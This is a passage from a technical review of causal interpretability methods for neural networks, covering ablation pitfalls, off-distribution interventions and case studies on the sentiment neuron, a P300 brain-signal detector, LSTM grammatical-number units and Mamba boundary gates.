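| None | 17.6 | 1.000 |
| A | 5.8 | 0.997 |
| B | 5.8 | 0.997 |
| A and B | −6.0 | 0.002 |

Someone who ablated the units one at a time and counted correct decisions would conclude that neither matters, although the detection depends on them completely. Ablating one unit does lower the log odds by 11.8, which reveals the dependence, so the score is worth recording as well as the decision.

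Even the score can fail to reveal a true backup. Suppose unit B receives the same input as unit A, but unit A suppresses it, so that unit B stays at 0 until unit A is ablated and then takes over. With a readout suited to one active unit, ablating unit A would not change the score. Unit B's event-related average in the normal run would also be flat, giving no reason to ablate it. Recording all the units while unit A is ablated can expose the backup as a new response. Ablating unit A while holding the other units at their values from the normal run then shows what unit A was contributing.

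*The Hydra Effect* (2023) found such compensation in trained language models. Ablating one attention layer made another layer compensate, even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and might be expected to encourage backups. Hu and colleagues describe a similar effect in mice. Planning activity recovered quickly after researchers briefly silenced one side of a frontal area, but not after they silenced both sides.

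Testing all combinations soon becomes impractical. A network of 50 units has 1,225 pairs and over two million sets of five. A shortcut is to remove the direction that separates targets from nontargets, which takes the signal out of all the units that share it. With $v$ as that direction, scaled to length 1, the new state is

$$\tilde h_t = h_t - (h_t \cdot v)\,v$$

In the small network, $v$ points equally along both units, and removing the projection onto $v$ sets both to zero. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) applies this replacement at every step of the run. If the resting level is not zero, the projection should instead be set to its usual value for nontargets.

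*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) recommends removing directions for the same reason. Ablating a single unit that distinguished grammatical words from content words changed a language model's predictions by a negligible amount, less than 0.001 nats, because training had spread the feature over many units. However, a signal can remain after one direction is removed if several directions carry it or if it is not linearly separable. Training a new probe on the altered states shows how much of the signal is left.

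### States the network never visits

Any intervention can put the network in a state that no real input produces. The output may then change because later steps handle the unfamiliar state badly, rather than because they normally use the response. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that copying one unit's activity from one trial into another can cause this even when both trials are ordinary. Suppose the natural states of two units fill a circle. Combining one unit's value at the circle's right edge with the other's value at the top gives a point 1.41 radii from the centre, outside the circle.

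They also give an example in which adding an average difference produces the right answer for the wrong reason. Three units contribute to a score, and a positive score means class A. Natural inputs from class A activate one of the first two units, and those from class B activate none. Adding the average difference between the classes to one class B input makes the score positive, but the whole effect comes from the third unit, which is inactive for every natural input.

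Some strange states are harmless, for example if the change lies in a direction that never affects the output. A common precaution is to measure how far the altered state is from normal ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the units normally vary and how they vary together. It flags distances above 2 by default. This would be far too low for a whole state of 50 units, because normal states would typically be about 7 from the mean. It is safer to base the threshold on the distances of normal states.

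An intervention's distance from natural states is a poor guide to whether it makes the kind of error in the three-unit example. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so they could be switched off to see which successful interventions depended on them. In a task about pronouns, two common distance measures were worse than chance at identifying those interventions, because the misleading interventions tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine ones.

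Liu and Chen got better results by rerunning each intervention while keeping all units further along the network within the range they cover in natural runs with the same answer. If the effect disappeared, it had depended on unusual activity. This check identified most of the misleading cases when individual units left their normal range, but it was unreliable when only the combination of values was unusual. In a recurrent network, the equivalent is to keep the units within their natural range at the time steps after the intervention.

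Their results also suggest the problem may be fairly rare in practice. In the original GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of the successful interventions relied on later units leaving their normal range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B. In a grammar task, about 30% of its successful interventions relied on this, after the researchers deliberately excluded the most obvious directions from the search.

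### Pathways that are normally idle

Patching a direction instead of a unit adds a further difficulty. In an example by Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, a network copies its input $x$ to the output through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

The first unit follows the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is 0 for every input. Only the third carries the input to the output. Suppose someone patches the direction that combines the first two units equally, from an input $x'$ into an input $x$. The state becomes $\left(\frac{x+x'}{2}, \frac{x'-x}{2}, x\right)$ and the output becomes $x'$, as if the patch had replaced the third unit's value. This happens because the patch transfers the difference between the inputs from the first unit to the second.

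The researcher can expose this by removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the output and patching only the rest. In the example, that leaves the second unit, which is 0 for both inputs, so the effect vanishes. Makelov and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 Small in a task where the model chooses between two names. Patching a learned direction in one layer removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the correct name, but only 13.5% once the ineffective part was taken out. For a direction learned at a different place in the model, the effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%, so the check does not reject every direction.

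Other researchers dispute the idea of an idle pathway. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that in their three-unit network the distinction depends on the choice of axes, because after a rotation the suspicious direction can take the role of the genuine one. But they argue that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix separate components.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a test that does not require settling this dispute. They compare the effect of the patch with the effect of copying the whole state at the same place. They prove that for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of the state add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts push the output in the opposite direction. In the GPT-2 case, patching the entire layer gave −8%, so the 46.7% was not an effect that the layer normally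 has.

Training a direction to have the largest possible effect makes such excesses more likely. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that directions trained this way often moved the output much further than the whole state did. Training them to match the whole state's effect instead removed most of the excess. Copying a single unit's response doesn't involve this training, but choosing the unit with the largest effect out of many introduces a milder form of the same bias.

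### General damage

An ablation can also reduce performance simply by damaging the network in general. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes a unit whose removal lowered a digit classifier's overall accuracy by 44.5 percentage points. Removing another unit affected one digit far more than the others but did not have an especially large effect overall. A selective effect like this is better evidence that a unit detects one kind of event than a large drop in overall accuracy is.

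Larger studies have also found that a unit's selectivity for a class hardly predicts how much removing it lowers overall accuracy, according to the summary in *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018). Other researchers replied that removing single units could still have large effects on individual classes, which overall accuracy does not show.

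Several controls help to distinguish a specific effect from damage:

- **Random sets of equal size.** Ablating the chosen set should lower target detection more than ablating nearly any random set with as many units. The random sets should also move the state about as far as the chosen one does, since removing quiet units is an easy comparison to beat.
- **Tasks and events that should not change.** An ablation that removes target detection should leave the detection of other events intact.
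- **Separate counts of hits and false alarms.** If a fifth of the trials contain targets, a broken network that always answers "no" is still right 80% of the time.

*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) found that removing class-selective units from an audio model affected classification more than removing random units. Accuracy for country and pop music even improved, perhaps because the model had relied too heavily on the removed units.

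Hawes and Nolan clamped the sixth principal component of their agent's activity, which held only 4.1% of the variance, and performance without a cue fell by 93%. Under the clamp, the activity stayed on its usual path and the units stayed within their usual range. Making all the recurrent weights 10% stronger also ruined performance, but it drove the activity far outside its normal region. The clamp therefore seems to have removed something the agent needs, although Hawes and Nolan could still decode location almost as well as before.

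### The sentiment neuron

The best-known case of a single meaningful unit in a recurrent network comes from *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained an LSTM variant with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. They then trained a simple classifier to tell positive reviews from negative ones using the network's final cell state, and noticed that it relied heavily on one unit. On IMDB film reviews, a threshold on this unit alone was right 92.30% of the time, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units.

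OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) reports large shifts in the unit's value as the network read words such as "best" and "horrendous", and also at the ends of sentences and phrases that contained no emotional word. An average aligned only to emotional words would miss part of this response.

Radford and colleagues had the network write reviews while they held its sentiment unit at +1 or −1 at every step. The reviews were mostly positive at +1 and mostly negative at −1, which supports the claim that the unit can influence the output. However, they give only sample reviews, with no count of how many matched the setting, and a few of the samples from the negative setting begin with praise, such as "Great little item". Holding the unit at an extreme value for a whole review is also unlike its normal behaviour.

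Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested how much sentiment classification depends on the sentiment neuron. They trained classifiers on all the units, on all except that neuron, and on that neuron alone. The table gives their accuracy in per cent on two sets of short film reviews (SST and MR), one of product reviews (CR) and one of long film reviews (IMDB).

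| Units available to the classifier | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the unit lowered the score by at most 0.7 points. On SST, most of 1,000 random sets of 100 units did better than the sentiment neuron alone. The unit is therefore an unusually compact summary of sentiment, but it is far from the only place where the network stores sentiment.

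Donnelly and Roegiest also found a weakness in using only the final state. Adding "Wonderful" to the end of every SST review lowered accuracy from 91.76% to 52.17%. A classifier that used the average state over the whole review still reached 89.13%. On the much longer IMDB reviews, one extra word made little difference to accuracy, but ten lowered it to 50.30%.

These results are compatible with the experiment on generated text. Donnelly and Roegiest trained a new classifier after each removal, so it could learn to use the remaining units. Their test shows that other units also carry sentiment information, but not whether the language model's own predictions depend on the removed unit, because it never ran the model's original readout without that unit. A more direct test would hold the unit at its mean while the network reads reviews and measure how much worse the network predicts the next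 character, especially in emotional words. Random units and neutral text would serve as controls, and removing the whole sentiment direction would show how much the other units compensate.

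## A worked case: a network that detects the P300 brain response

A brain-computer interface translates brain activity into commands for a device. One common type flashes several images in turn and looks for the P300 response that follows the image the user wants, so someone who cannot move can choose a lamp or a telephone by paying attention to its picture. Oliva and colleagues trained recurrent networks to recognise that response. After plotting the hidden units of a standard network, they concluded that it detected targets early but made poor use of that information. They added a layer to correct this, and balanced accuracy rose from 0.71 to 0.80. The improvement looks solid, but it doesn't show that the diagnosis was right, because none of their experiments changed the hidden activity of the original network.

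### The recordings and the network

Hoffmann, Vesin and colleagues made the recordings for *An efficient P300-based brain-computer interface for disabled subjects* (2008). Four disabled people and four doctoral students watched six images on a screen and silently counted the flashes of one target image. Each flash lasted 100 milliseconds, and a new one began every 400 milliseconds. Every block of six flashes contained each image once, in random order, so one flash in six was a target. In the averaged signal from a parietal electrode, the P300 peaked at around 300 milliseconds in the students and around 500 in the disabled participants.

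Each person completed four sessions of six runs, and Oliva and colleagues used 20 blocks from each run, so each session provides 720 one-second windows, 120 of them for targets. Each window starts at a flash and contains voltages from 32 electrodes at 31.25-millisecond intervals.

Oliva and colleagues used 50-unit Elman networks that produce an output only at the last step. For each user, they trained the networks on three sessions and tested them on the fourth, rotating which session was held out. They gave nontargets less weight in training because targets are rare. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of targets and the share of nontargets classified correctly. A network that labels every stimulus a nontarget scores 0.5.

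### Early differences and a late peak

The plot shows the absolute differences between the target and nontarget averages for one network, trained on user 1, session 1. The differences rose between 250 and 375 milliseconds and again between 500 and 687.5 milliseconds, and were largest at the last step.

Oliva and colleagues took the early rises as a sign that useful information appears well before the decision. Their descriptions of how the network uses this information don't quite agree. In one passage they write that "the model does not exploit these intermediate signals", because the prediction depends only on the final state. In another they explain that intermediate inputs do influence the output through the recurrent connections, although the information may degrade on the way. In their conclusion, they say more mildly that the standard network does not use the early markers effectively.

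A network read only at its last output can still use an early response, because its final state depends on every earlier one. The strong version therefore does not follow from the design. The mild version is plausible, since a signal can fade over 20 recurrent steps, but difference curves cannot show how much of it remains.

The curves also lack a null distribution, so a reader can't tell how far the two rises exceed the noise. Relabelling the targets run by run would provide one. Hoffmann and colleagues made each image the target in one of the six runs, so each session allows 720 assignments of target images to runs.

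Even an untrained network would probably show real differences at these times, because the P300 is in the input. Training should produce the peak at the last step, since the training error depends on the output at that step. If the plotted windows were also used for training, part of that peak would come from overfitting.

### A layer that reads all 32 steps

The remedy, which Oliva and colleagues call the Post-Recurrent Module, replaces the last output with a weighted sum of the outputs at all steps:

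$$p = \sigma\!\left(\sum_{t=1}^{32} w^p_t\, y_t + b^p\right)$$

Each $y_t$ is the network's ordinary output at step $t$, calculated with the same readout weights at every step. The added layer therefore receives one number per step, not the activity of the 50 hidden units, and adds only 33 parameters. The standard network had a balanced accuracy of 0.71 ± 0.06, the same as the linear classifier that Hoffmann and colleagues used (0.71 ± 0.05). With the added layer, the network's balanced accuracy was 0.80 ± 0.05.

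The layer's weights can show which time steps matter. Without regularisation, they were spread over much of the window. Oliva and colleagues then added an L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute size of each weight and so pushes unhelpful ones towards zero. In a network for user 1, the remaining weight was concentrated at 375–500 and 750–900 milliseconds.

The first region is consistent with the P300. Oliva and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the second region. It might reflect later brain responses, known as N750 and N900, or it might come from the overlap between windows. If the overlap is the cause, the network would be detecting a P300 to the next image, which would indicate that the current image was not the target.

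To check that the pattern was not specific to one network, the researchers trained 400 networks for each of the eight users, 100 per session, and averaged the absolute weights. The networks used information from about 300 milliseconds onwards, including after 750 milliseconds, with clear differences between users. This rules out an accident of one random start, but it doesn't show which of the two readings is correct, because the windows overlap in the same way in all 3,200 networks.

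### The next flash in the same window

The order of the flashes makes the overlap informative, because target and nontarget windows differ in what follows the first flash. A target can follow another target only if the target image comes last in one block and first in the next, which happens after 1 in 36 targets (2.8%). After a nontarget, the next flash is a target 19.4% of the time.

The gap between those two percentages is exactly one sixth. If responses add up, the difference between the average target and nontarget windows contains an upside-down copy of the P300 effect, one sixth as large and 400 milliseconds later. Using regression to correct for overlap could remove this copy from the averages, but the network receives the uncorrected windows.

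Moving the layer's first region by 400 milliseconds gives 775–900 milliseconds, almost exactly the second region. This favours the overlap reading. The other reading has weaker support because the study Oliva and colleagues cite for the late responses used a different task. In that study, *Physiological and Medico-Social Research Trends of the Wave P300*, Lytaev and Vatamaniuk (2021) recorded 26 healthy young men classifying images with incomplete features.

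A third possibility is that the second region reflects earlier input rather than late input. The output $y_t$ depends on everything the network has read up to step $t$, so a large weight at 800 milliseconds could mean that the network has by then finished processing a P300 from 400 milliseconds earlier. The layer's weights show when an output is useful, which can be later than when the relevant voltage arrived.

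Two checks would help here without any new training:

- **Look at the signs.** Oliva and colleagues plotted absolute weights. If a P300-like response raises $y_t$ whenever it occurs, the overlap reading predicts positive weights in the first region and negative ones in the second.
- **Split the nontarget windows.** Under the overlap reading, the network should give a lower target probability to nontargets that come just before a target than to other nontargets.

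The flash order also limits how well a network could do without using the response to the current flash. If it recognised every target that came next, and answered "target" whenever the next flash was not a target, it would be right for 97.2% of targets and 19.4% of nontargets, a balanced accuracy of 0.58. The standard network scored 0.71, so it must have used something else, most likely the response to the current flash. Unless much of that response lasts beyond 700 milliseconds, the network carried information forward over many steps. This evidence is indirect, but it makes the claim that the network did not use its intermediate signals hard to defend.

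### More features than windows

Oliva and colleagues supported their diagnosis with a linear discriminant analysis, which finds the weighted sum of features that best separates two classes. They applied it once to the last hidden state and once to the hidden states from all 32 steps together. In the plots, targets and nontargets overlapped less when the analysis used the hidden states from all the steps.

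The second analysis can fit noise much more easily than the first. The last state has 50 features and all the states together have 1,600, while a session has 720 windows. For two classes, the analysis is equivalent to a least-squares regression on the class labels. If the labels were shuffled, a regression with 50 features would still explain about 7% of their variance on average. With more independent features than windows, the regression would explain all the variance, and the plot would show perfect separation of two meaningless classes. Hidden activity is smooth, so the 1,600 features are not fully independent, but there are enough of them for overfitting alone to make the second plot look much better than the first.

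The comparison would be informative on windows held out from both the analysis and the network's training. Oliva and colleagues do not state that they used such windows, and they give no accuracy for either version. The plots therefore provide little evidence that earlier states contain information missing from the last one.

Hoffmann and colleagues had run into the same problem with these recordings. They trained a plain discriminant analysis on about 2,430 windows and tested it on a separate session. With 8 electrodes, or 256 features, the communication speed averaged 22.0 bits per minute. With all 32 electrodes, or 1,024 features, it fell to 16.4. The extra electrodes did carry useful information, since a regularised version of the method improved from 22.6 to 28.8 with them, but the plain version lost more to overfitting than it gained.

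### What the gain in accuracy supports

The comparison between networks is better supported, because Oliva and colleagues measured accuracy on sessions left out of training. If the ± values are standard deviations across the eight users, the gain of 0.09 is more than three standard errors, even without comparing each user's two scores directly, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The claim of a 9% improvement over the state of the art is more doubtful, because the outside baseline dates from 2008. Chevallier, Carrara and colleagues (2024), in *The largest EEG-based BCI reproducibility study for open science*, tested five newer methods on the same recordings. The best reached an area under the curve of 0.843, meaning that a random target had an 84.3% chance of scoring higher than a random nontarget. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, this would correspond to a balanced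 accuracy of about 0.76. The added layer may therefore still be ahead, but the comparison is rough. Chevallier and colleagues trained and tested within a single session, which avoids differences between sessions but leaves less training data.

The cause of the gain is less clear. The layer and the recurrent network learned together, so the improved network has different recurrent weights from the original. In the original, the training error enters at step 32 and must pass back through about 20 steps to affect how the network handles a P300 at 375 milliseconds. With the added layer, the error also reaches every step directly, so the new network may have learned to detect the P300 better. In that case, the gain would be weak evidence about whether the original network detected the P300 and then failed to use it.

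An earlier result from the same group suggests that the learned weights may not be essential. *Enhancing P300 Detection in Brain-Computer Interfaces with Interpretable Post-processing* (2023) reports gains of more than 9% both for a weighted layer and for taking a maximum. If that maximum runs over the outputs at all steps, the network can output "target" at whichever step the evidence is clearest and doesn't have to preserve the answer until the end. The gains are equally compatible with the standard network losing information over time and with it being harder to train.

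The timing also supports Oliva and colleagues. According to the review *Application of the P300 Event-Related Potential in the Diagnosis of Epilepsy Disorder*, the P300 appears from 250 to 500 milliseconds after a rare stimulus. The layer could have put its weight on any of the 32 steps, and its first region falls inside that range. The improved network therefore probably relies on the P300, but this does not show what the original network relied on.

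### Relevance at the front of the head

Oliva and colleagues also asked which electrodes matter. They defined an electrode's relevance as the sum of the absolute weights from it to the 50 hidden units, again with an L1 penalty. For user 8, the most relevant electrodes were O1 and O2 at the back of the head and Pz at the top. For user 1, they were Fp1 and Fp2 on the forehead, followed by P8 on the side towards the back.

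User 8's result fits what researchers know about these interfaces. The P300 is usually largest at parietal and central electrodes. Users also tend to look at the image they are counting, and *Improving the Efficacy of ERP-Based BCIs* cites evidence that P300 spelling systems work much less well when people can't move their eyes. A flash at the centre of gaze could produce a stronger response in the visual areas at the back of the head.

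User 1's result needs more explanation. Oliva and colleagues cite work in which the P300 shifts towards frontal areas in some attention tasks. But Fp1 and Fp2 sit just above the eyes, where blinks and eye movements produce much larger voltages than the brain does. Hoffmann and colleagues limited these large voltages by clipping the highest and lowest tenth of the values at each electrode. Oliva and colleagues describe the same filtering and downsampling but do not mention the clipping.

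Eye activity could help the network if it differs after targets. Callara, Greco and colleagues found such a difference in another oddball experiment (*Neuronal correlates of eyeblinks are an expression of primary consciousness phenomena*, 2023). On average, blinks came 779 milliseconds after targets and 595 milliseconds after other stimuli. The average for targets falls within the layer's second region. However, participants pressed a button for each target, and the press seemed to account for the delay. The stimuli also came two to three seconds apart. People who silently count flashes that come every 400 milliseconds may blink quite differently.

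A large weight can also fall on an electrode that carries no information about targets at all. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives an example with two channels, where $s$ is the signal and $d$ is a disturbance:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d, \qquad \hat{s} = x_1 - x_2$$

The best weights are 1 and −1, so the second channel looks as important as the first, although it only cancels the disturbance. A network might use a forehead electrode in this way, to subtract eye activity from the other electrodes' signals. Gradients have the same problem, because in a linear model they equal the weights, as *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) points out. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) lists several other popular methods that also assign importance to such channels.

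A second map narrows the possibilities somewhat. Oliva and colleagues made it by multiplying each input value by its gradient and averaging the results over the target windows. In the two-channel example, the second channel's relevance would average to zero if the disturbance was unrelated to the flashes and had a mean of zero. For user 1, Fp1 and Fp2 still stood out, mainly in the first 625 milliseconds. This suggests that the voltage at the forehead changes after a flash, though it doesn't show whether the change comes from the brain or the eyes.

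Hoffmann and colleagues' results also suggest that some electrodes in this group are useful for this person, assuming that user 1 is their subject 1. With their regularised classifier, communication speed rose from 7.7 to 13.0 bits per minute when they increased the number of electrodes from 16 to 32. Fp1 and Fp2 were among the 16 they added, but so were 14 others. Retraining the network without Fp1 and Fp2 would show how much it depends on them. Removing the blink signal from all the electrodes and retraining would help show whether the useful part of the signal comes from the eyes.

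Oliva and colleagues do not state whether the network behind the second map had the added layer. If it did not, the map contradicts the claim that the standard network does not use its early signals, since the output at step 32 would depend mainly on the first 20 steps. If the network did have the added layer, the map provides no evidence about the standard network.

### Tests on the original network

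To test whether the original network used its early response, a researcher would have to keep its weights fixed and change its hidden activity on windows from the left-out session. Using only windows where the flashes just before and after were nontargets would keep neighbouring targets from confusing the result. About 113 of the 120 targets and 373 of the 600 nontargets in a session meet this condition.

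The most direct test patches the whole hidden state at step 12, or 375 milliseconds, from a nontarget window into a target window. In an Elman network, the first 12 steps can affect the answer only through $h_{12}$, so this swap removes the whole early response and leaves the later input intact. With $z$ as the log odds at the last step, averaged over many pairs of windows, the share of the final response that depends on the first $k$ steps is

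$$F_k = \frac{\bar z_{\text{target}} - \bar z_{\text{swapped at }k}}{\bar z_{\text{target}} - \bar z_{\text{nontarget}}}$$

If $F_{12}$ is close to 0, the network does not, on average, use its early response. If it is 0.3, 30% of the difference between targets and nontargets in the final score passes through the state at 375 milliseconds. Repeating the swap at step 22 would include the second rise in the difference curves.

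The swap replaces everything in the state, including activity unrelated to the plotted response. A narrower test resets $h_{12}$ only along the direction that separates targets from nontargets, and repeats the reset along random directions as a control. Ablating the units with the largest readout weights would be a poor substitute, because a unit can carry the early response forward while contributing little to the readout. *Detecting P300-ERPs Building a Post-validation Neural Ensemble with Informative Neurons* (2023), also from this group, ranks units by those weights and suggests that some units it discards may maintain the hidden state.

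These two tests measure only the information the network used. To check whether it also had information it failed to use, the researcher can train one regularised classifier on the original network's last hidden state and another on its states at all 32 steps, then compare their scores on the left-out session. If the first classifier scores near 0.71 and the second about 0.80, the original network had information that it lost before the last step, as Oliva and colleagues believe. If both score near 0.71, the added layer probably helped by changing what the network learned to detect.

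## Three networks tested by intervention: grammatical number, text boundaries and planning

Unlike the experiments on the P300 network, experiments on three other kinds of recurrent network changed the hidden activity that researchers wanted to explain. These networks are an LSTM that predicts the next word, the Mamba family of language models, and an agent that plays a box-pushing puzzle. The experiments differed widely in how precisely they located the mechanism. Researchers narrowed it down to two units in the LSTM, but in one version of Mamba they found a second set of components that mattered as much as the first and barely overlapped with it.

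### Two units for singular and plural

In "the boys near the car greet the guy", the verb has to agree with "boys", although "car" is closer. Lakretz and colleagues studied an LSTM that had learned to do this from Wikipedia text alone, by predicting the next word. The network has two layers of 650 hidden units. They built test sentences from templates, 600 for each combination of singular and plural nouns, and counted how often the network gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

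When the researchers set each unit to zero in turn, units 776 and 988, both in the second layer, stood out. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Little change" means a drop of less than 10%.

| Start of the sentence | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys near the car | 92.0 | 48.0 | Little change |
| The boy near the cars | 87.2 | Little change | 54.2 |
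| The boys near the cars | 99.0 | 78.3 | Little change |
| The boy near the car | 99.2 | Little change | Little change |

Removing unit 776 lowers accuracy only for plural subjects, and removing unit 988 lowers it only for singular ones. General damage to the network would have lowered accuracy for both, so each ablation serves as a control for the other. The constructed sentences were essential for finding unit 988, because removing it had little effect on a mixed set of sentences from real text. Removing unit 776 lowered accuracy on that set from 93.9% to 75.3%.

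### The gates at each word

The LSTM equations say what a unit must do to carry a subject's number past another noun. For unit 776 and "the boys near the car", the ideal gate values are:

| Word read | Input gate | Forget gate | Effect on the cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| boys | 1 | 0 | Clears the old content and stores "plural" |
| near | 0 | 1 | Keeps the stored value |
| the | 0 | 1 | Keeps the stored value |
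| car | 0 | 1 | Keeps the stored value despite the singular noun |

The output gate must be open by the time the network has read "car", because the network predicts "greet" at that step. Lakretz and colleagues made no precise predictions for words outside this stretch.

The same sentence is a harder test for unit 988, which should ignore both "boys", because it is plural, and "car", because it is singular but not the subject. The unit's input gate therefore has to depend on a noun's role in the sentence as well as its number.

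The average gate and cell values of both units followed this scheme, except that the input gate was lower but not fully closed at the word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns, in which the second noun carries the number. The singular unit does seem to write to its cell more than once. Its cell value was below −1 just before the verb, and a single write cannot exceed 1 in magnitude because the gate and the candidate value are both smaller than that.

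A cell value that jumps at "boys" and stays there until the verb would match a simple template for "the subject is plural", but several mechanisms could produce that curve. For example, the unit might copy the number from another unit at every step. That would require an open input gate throughout, whereas storage requires a closed input gate and a forget gate near 1. The gate predictions therefore distinguish these explanations, and each could have failed separately. Ablation had also independently identified the two units, so the match isn't the result of searching 1,300 curves for one that fit.

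The evidence still has two weaknesses. The researchers judged the match by eye, and they observed the gates without changing them. A direct test would force unit 776's input gate open at "car" and check whether the network switches to "greets".

The readout weights provide further support, because the weights to singular and plural verbs were clearly separated for both number units but not for two arbitrary units that the researchers checked. Both number units store their preferred number as a negative value, and their weights to the matching verb forms are also negative, so the product raises the scores of those verbs. For example, a unit with an activity of −0.8 and a weight of −0.5 to "greet" adds 0.4 to the score of "greet".

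### Units that follow the latest noun

Ablating either number unit made little difference in easy sentences such as "the boy probably greets the guy". To find out which other units encode number, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activity of all the other units at the subject, then applied it to their activity at later words. They used only sentences in which the two nouns differed in number.

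The classifier did well until just before the second noun, when its area under the curve fell to zero. Chance is 0.5, so zero means it ranked the examples in exactly the wrong order. This happened because these units had switched to encoding the number of the second noun. Classifiers trained on either number unit alone stayed accurate throughout.

The researchers identified ten such short-range units in the second layer, with readout weights like those of the number units. Ablating all ten lowered accuracy on the easy sentences more than ablating random sets of ten did, so several units carry number information in these sentences.

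The short-range units may also explain some of the network's mistakes. Lakretz and colleagues found that the long-range units nearly always held the correct grammatical number, even when the network chose the wrong verb form. The short-range units could have outweighed them in the readout, though no experiment tested this.

### A unit that seems to control the gates

Some signal must control when the number units store their input and when they ignore it. To find units that track sentence structure, Lakretz and colleagues used a regression on all the hidden units to predict syntactic depth, the number of phrases open at each word. They chose sentences in which depth was not correlated with word position, because otherwise any unit that counted words would have seemed to track depth. The regression predicted depth with an $R^2$ of 0.85 and gave a small group of units unusually high weights.

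One of them, unit 1150, had a particularly clear time course, rising from the subject to the verb and dropping sharply afterwards, even when a relative clause with its own verb came in between. Its weights to the number units, 776 and 988, were also extreme. Measured in standard deviations from the average incoming weight, they were 8.1 and 11.2 for the forget gates and −16.2 and −7.2 for the input gates. While unit 1150 is positive, it therefore pushes the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, which is what storage requires. After the verb, it turns negative and pushes both sets of gates in the opposite direction.

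The wiring diagram is convincing, but the causal evidence for unit 1150 is weaker than for the number units. In most of the tests with a noun between the subject and verb, ablating the whole group of syntax units lowered accuracy more than ablating random sets of the same size. Ablating unit 1150 alone reduced accuracy to chance less consistently than ablating a number unit did. The diagram could still be right, because a unit set to zero pushes the gates neither way, and other inputs may keep them in place. A better test would be to hold the unit at its negative, after-the-verb value while the network reads "near the car". If the diagram is right, the number of "car" should then overwrite the number of "boys".

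The main findings held up in networks that the researchers trained from other random starts and with other settings.

### Text boundaries in Mamba

The study of number units started from ablation and then looked at time courses. In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) reversed this order, first labelling parts of Mamba models by their response to an event and then testing whether those parts had the expected effect.

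The event is a text boundary, such as a line break or the special marker at the beginning of a text. Mamba's gate value, written $\Delta$, controls how far the current token overwrites the state, and it is unusually high at boundaries. Jiang and Zhang call this the state sink, after the attention sink in transformers, where the first token receives a large share of the attention. The gate value is

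$$\Delta_t = \ln(1 + e^{a_t}), \qquad a_t = u_t + b$$

where $u_t$ depends on the current token and $b$ is a learned constant. In Mamba-1 every channel of the state has its own gate. Mamba-2 groups the channels into heads, and all the channels in a head share one gate.

To label a channel or head, Jiang and Zhang averaged $a_t$ over all tokens of one kind in 30 documents and subtracted its average over reference tokens. This is a difference curve with a single lag. They counted a unit as a specialist for the beginning of the text if this difference exceeded 0.5 only for that kind of token. These specialists made up 29% of the channels in the largest Mamba-1 model and 5% of the heads in the largest Mamba-2 model.

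They measured effects as changes in the model's loss, in nats. The loss on a token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. An increase of 1 nat divides that probability by $e$ (about 2.7). An increase of 0.16 nats lowers it by 15%, and one of 7.3 nats divides it by nearly 1,500.

In Mamba-1, the labels identified channels that mattered at the beginning of a text. Silencing the specialists raised the loss on the first eight tokens by more than silencing the same number of random channels, by 3.76 nats in the smallest model and 2.13 in the largest. Setting only the specialists' gate values to zero had most of the same effect (3.02 out of 3.97 nats in the smallest model and 1.71 out of 1.87 in the largest). The effect was specific to the beginning of a text. When the largest model predicted line breaks, zeroing the specialists' gates did less harm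 than zeroing those of random channels.

### Two rival sets of heads

In Mamba-2, silencing the specialist heads also raised the loss more than silencing random heads did. Jiang and Zhang then used a second probe, which selected the most strongly activated heads, but the two selections shared only 13 of 254 heads in the larger model and only 11 in the smaller one. The table shows the extra loss in nats, relative to random sets of the same size, on the tokens after the beginning of a text and on line breaks.

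| Heads silenced | Smaller model, beginning | Smaller model, line breaks | Larger model, beginning | Larger model, line breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 0.81 | 1.76 | 1.70 | 6.79 |
| Second set | 3.22 | 8.24 | 2.40 | 7.34 |
| Specialists without the shared heads | −1.11 | −1.29 | 0.82 | 6.58 |
| Second set without the shared heads | 2.01 | 3.53 | −0.16 | 1.68 |

The second set had at least as large an effect in every column, so the first probe had not found all the heads that matter. The lower two rows show the effect of each set without the heads they share. In the smaller model, the remaining specialists raised the loss less than random heads did. In the larger model, the second set lost its effect on the beginning of a text. The few shared heads therefore account for much of the effect, but not all of it, because in every column at least one of the two sets still raises the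 loss without them.

Jiang and Zhang next tested whether the gate response itself matters. They kept the specialist heads the same and changed only the gate signal that the probe had read. In the two Mamba-2 models, this changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while suppressing the output of the same heads raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. The heads' heightened gate response to boundaries therefore accounts for little of their effect on the loss.

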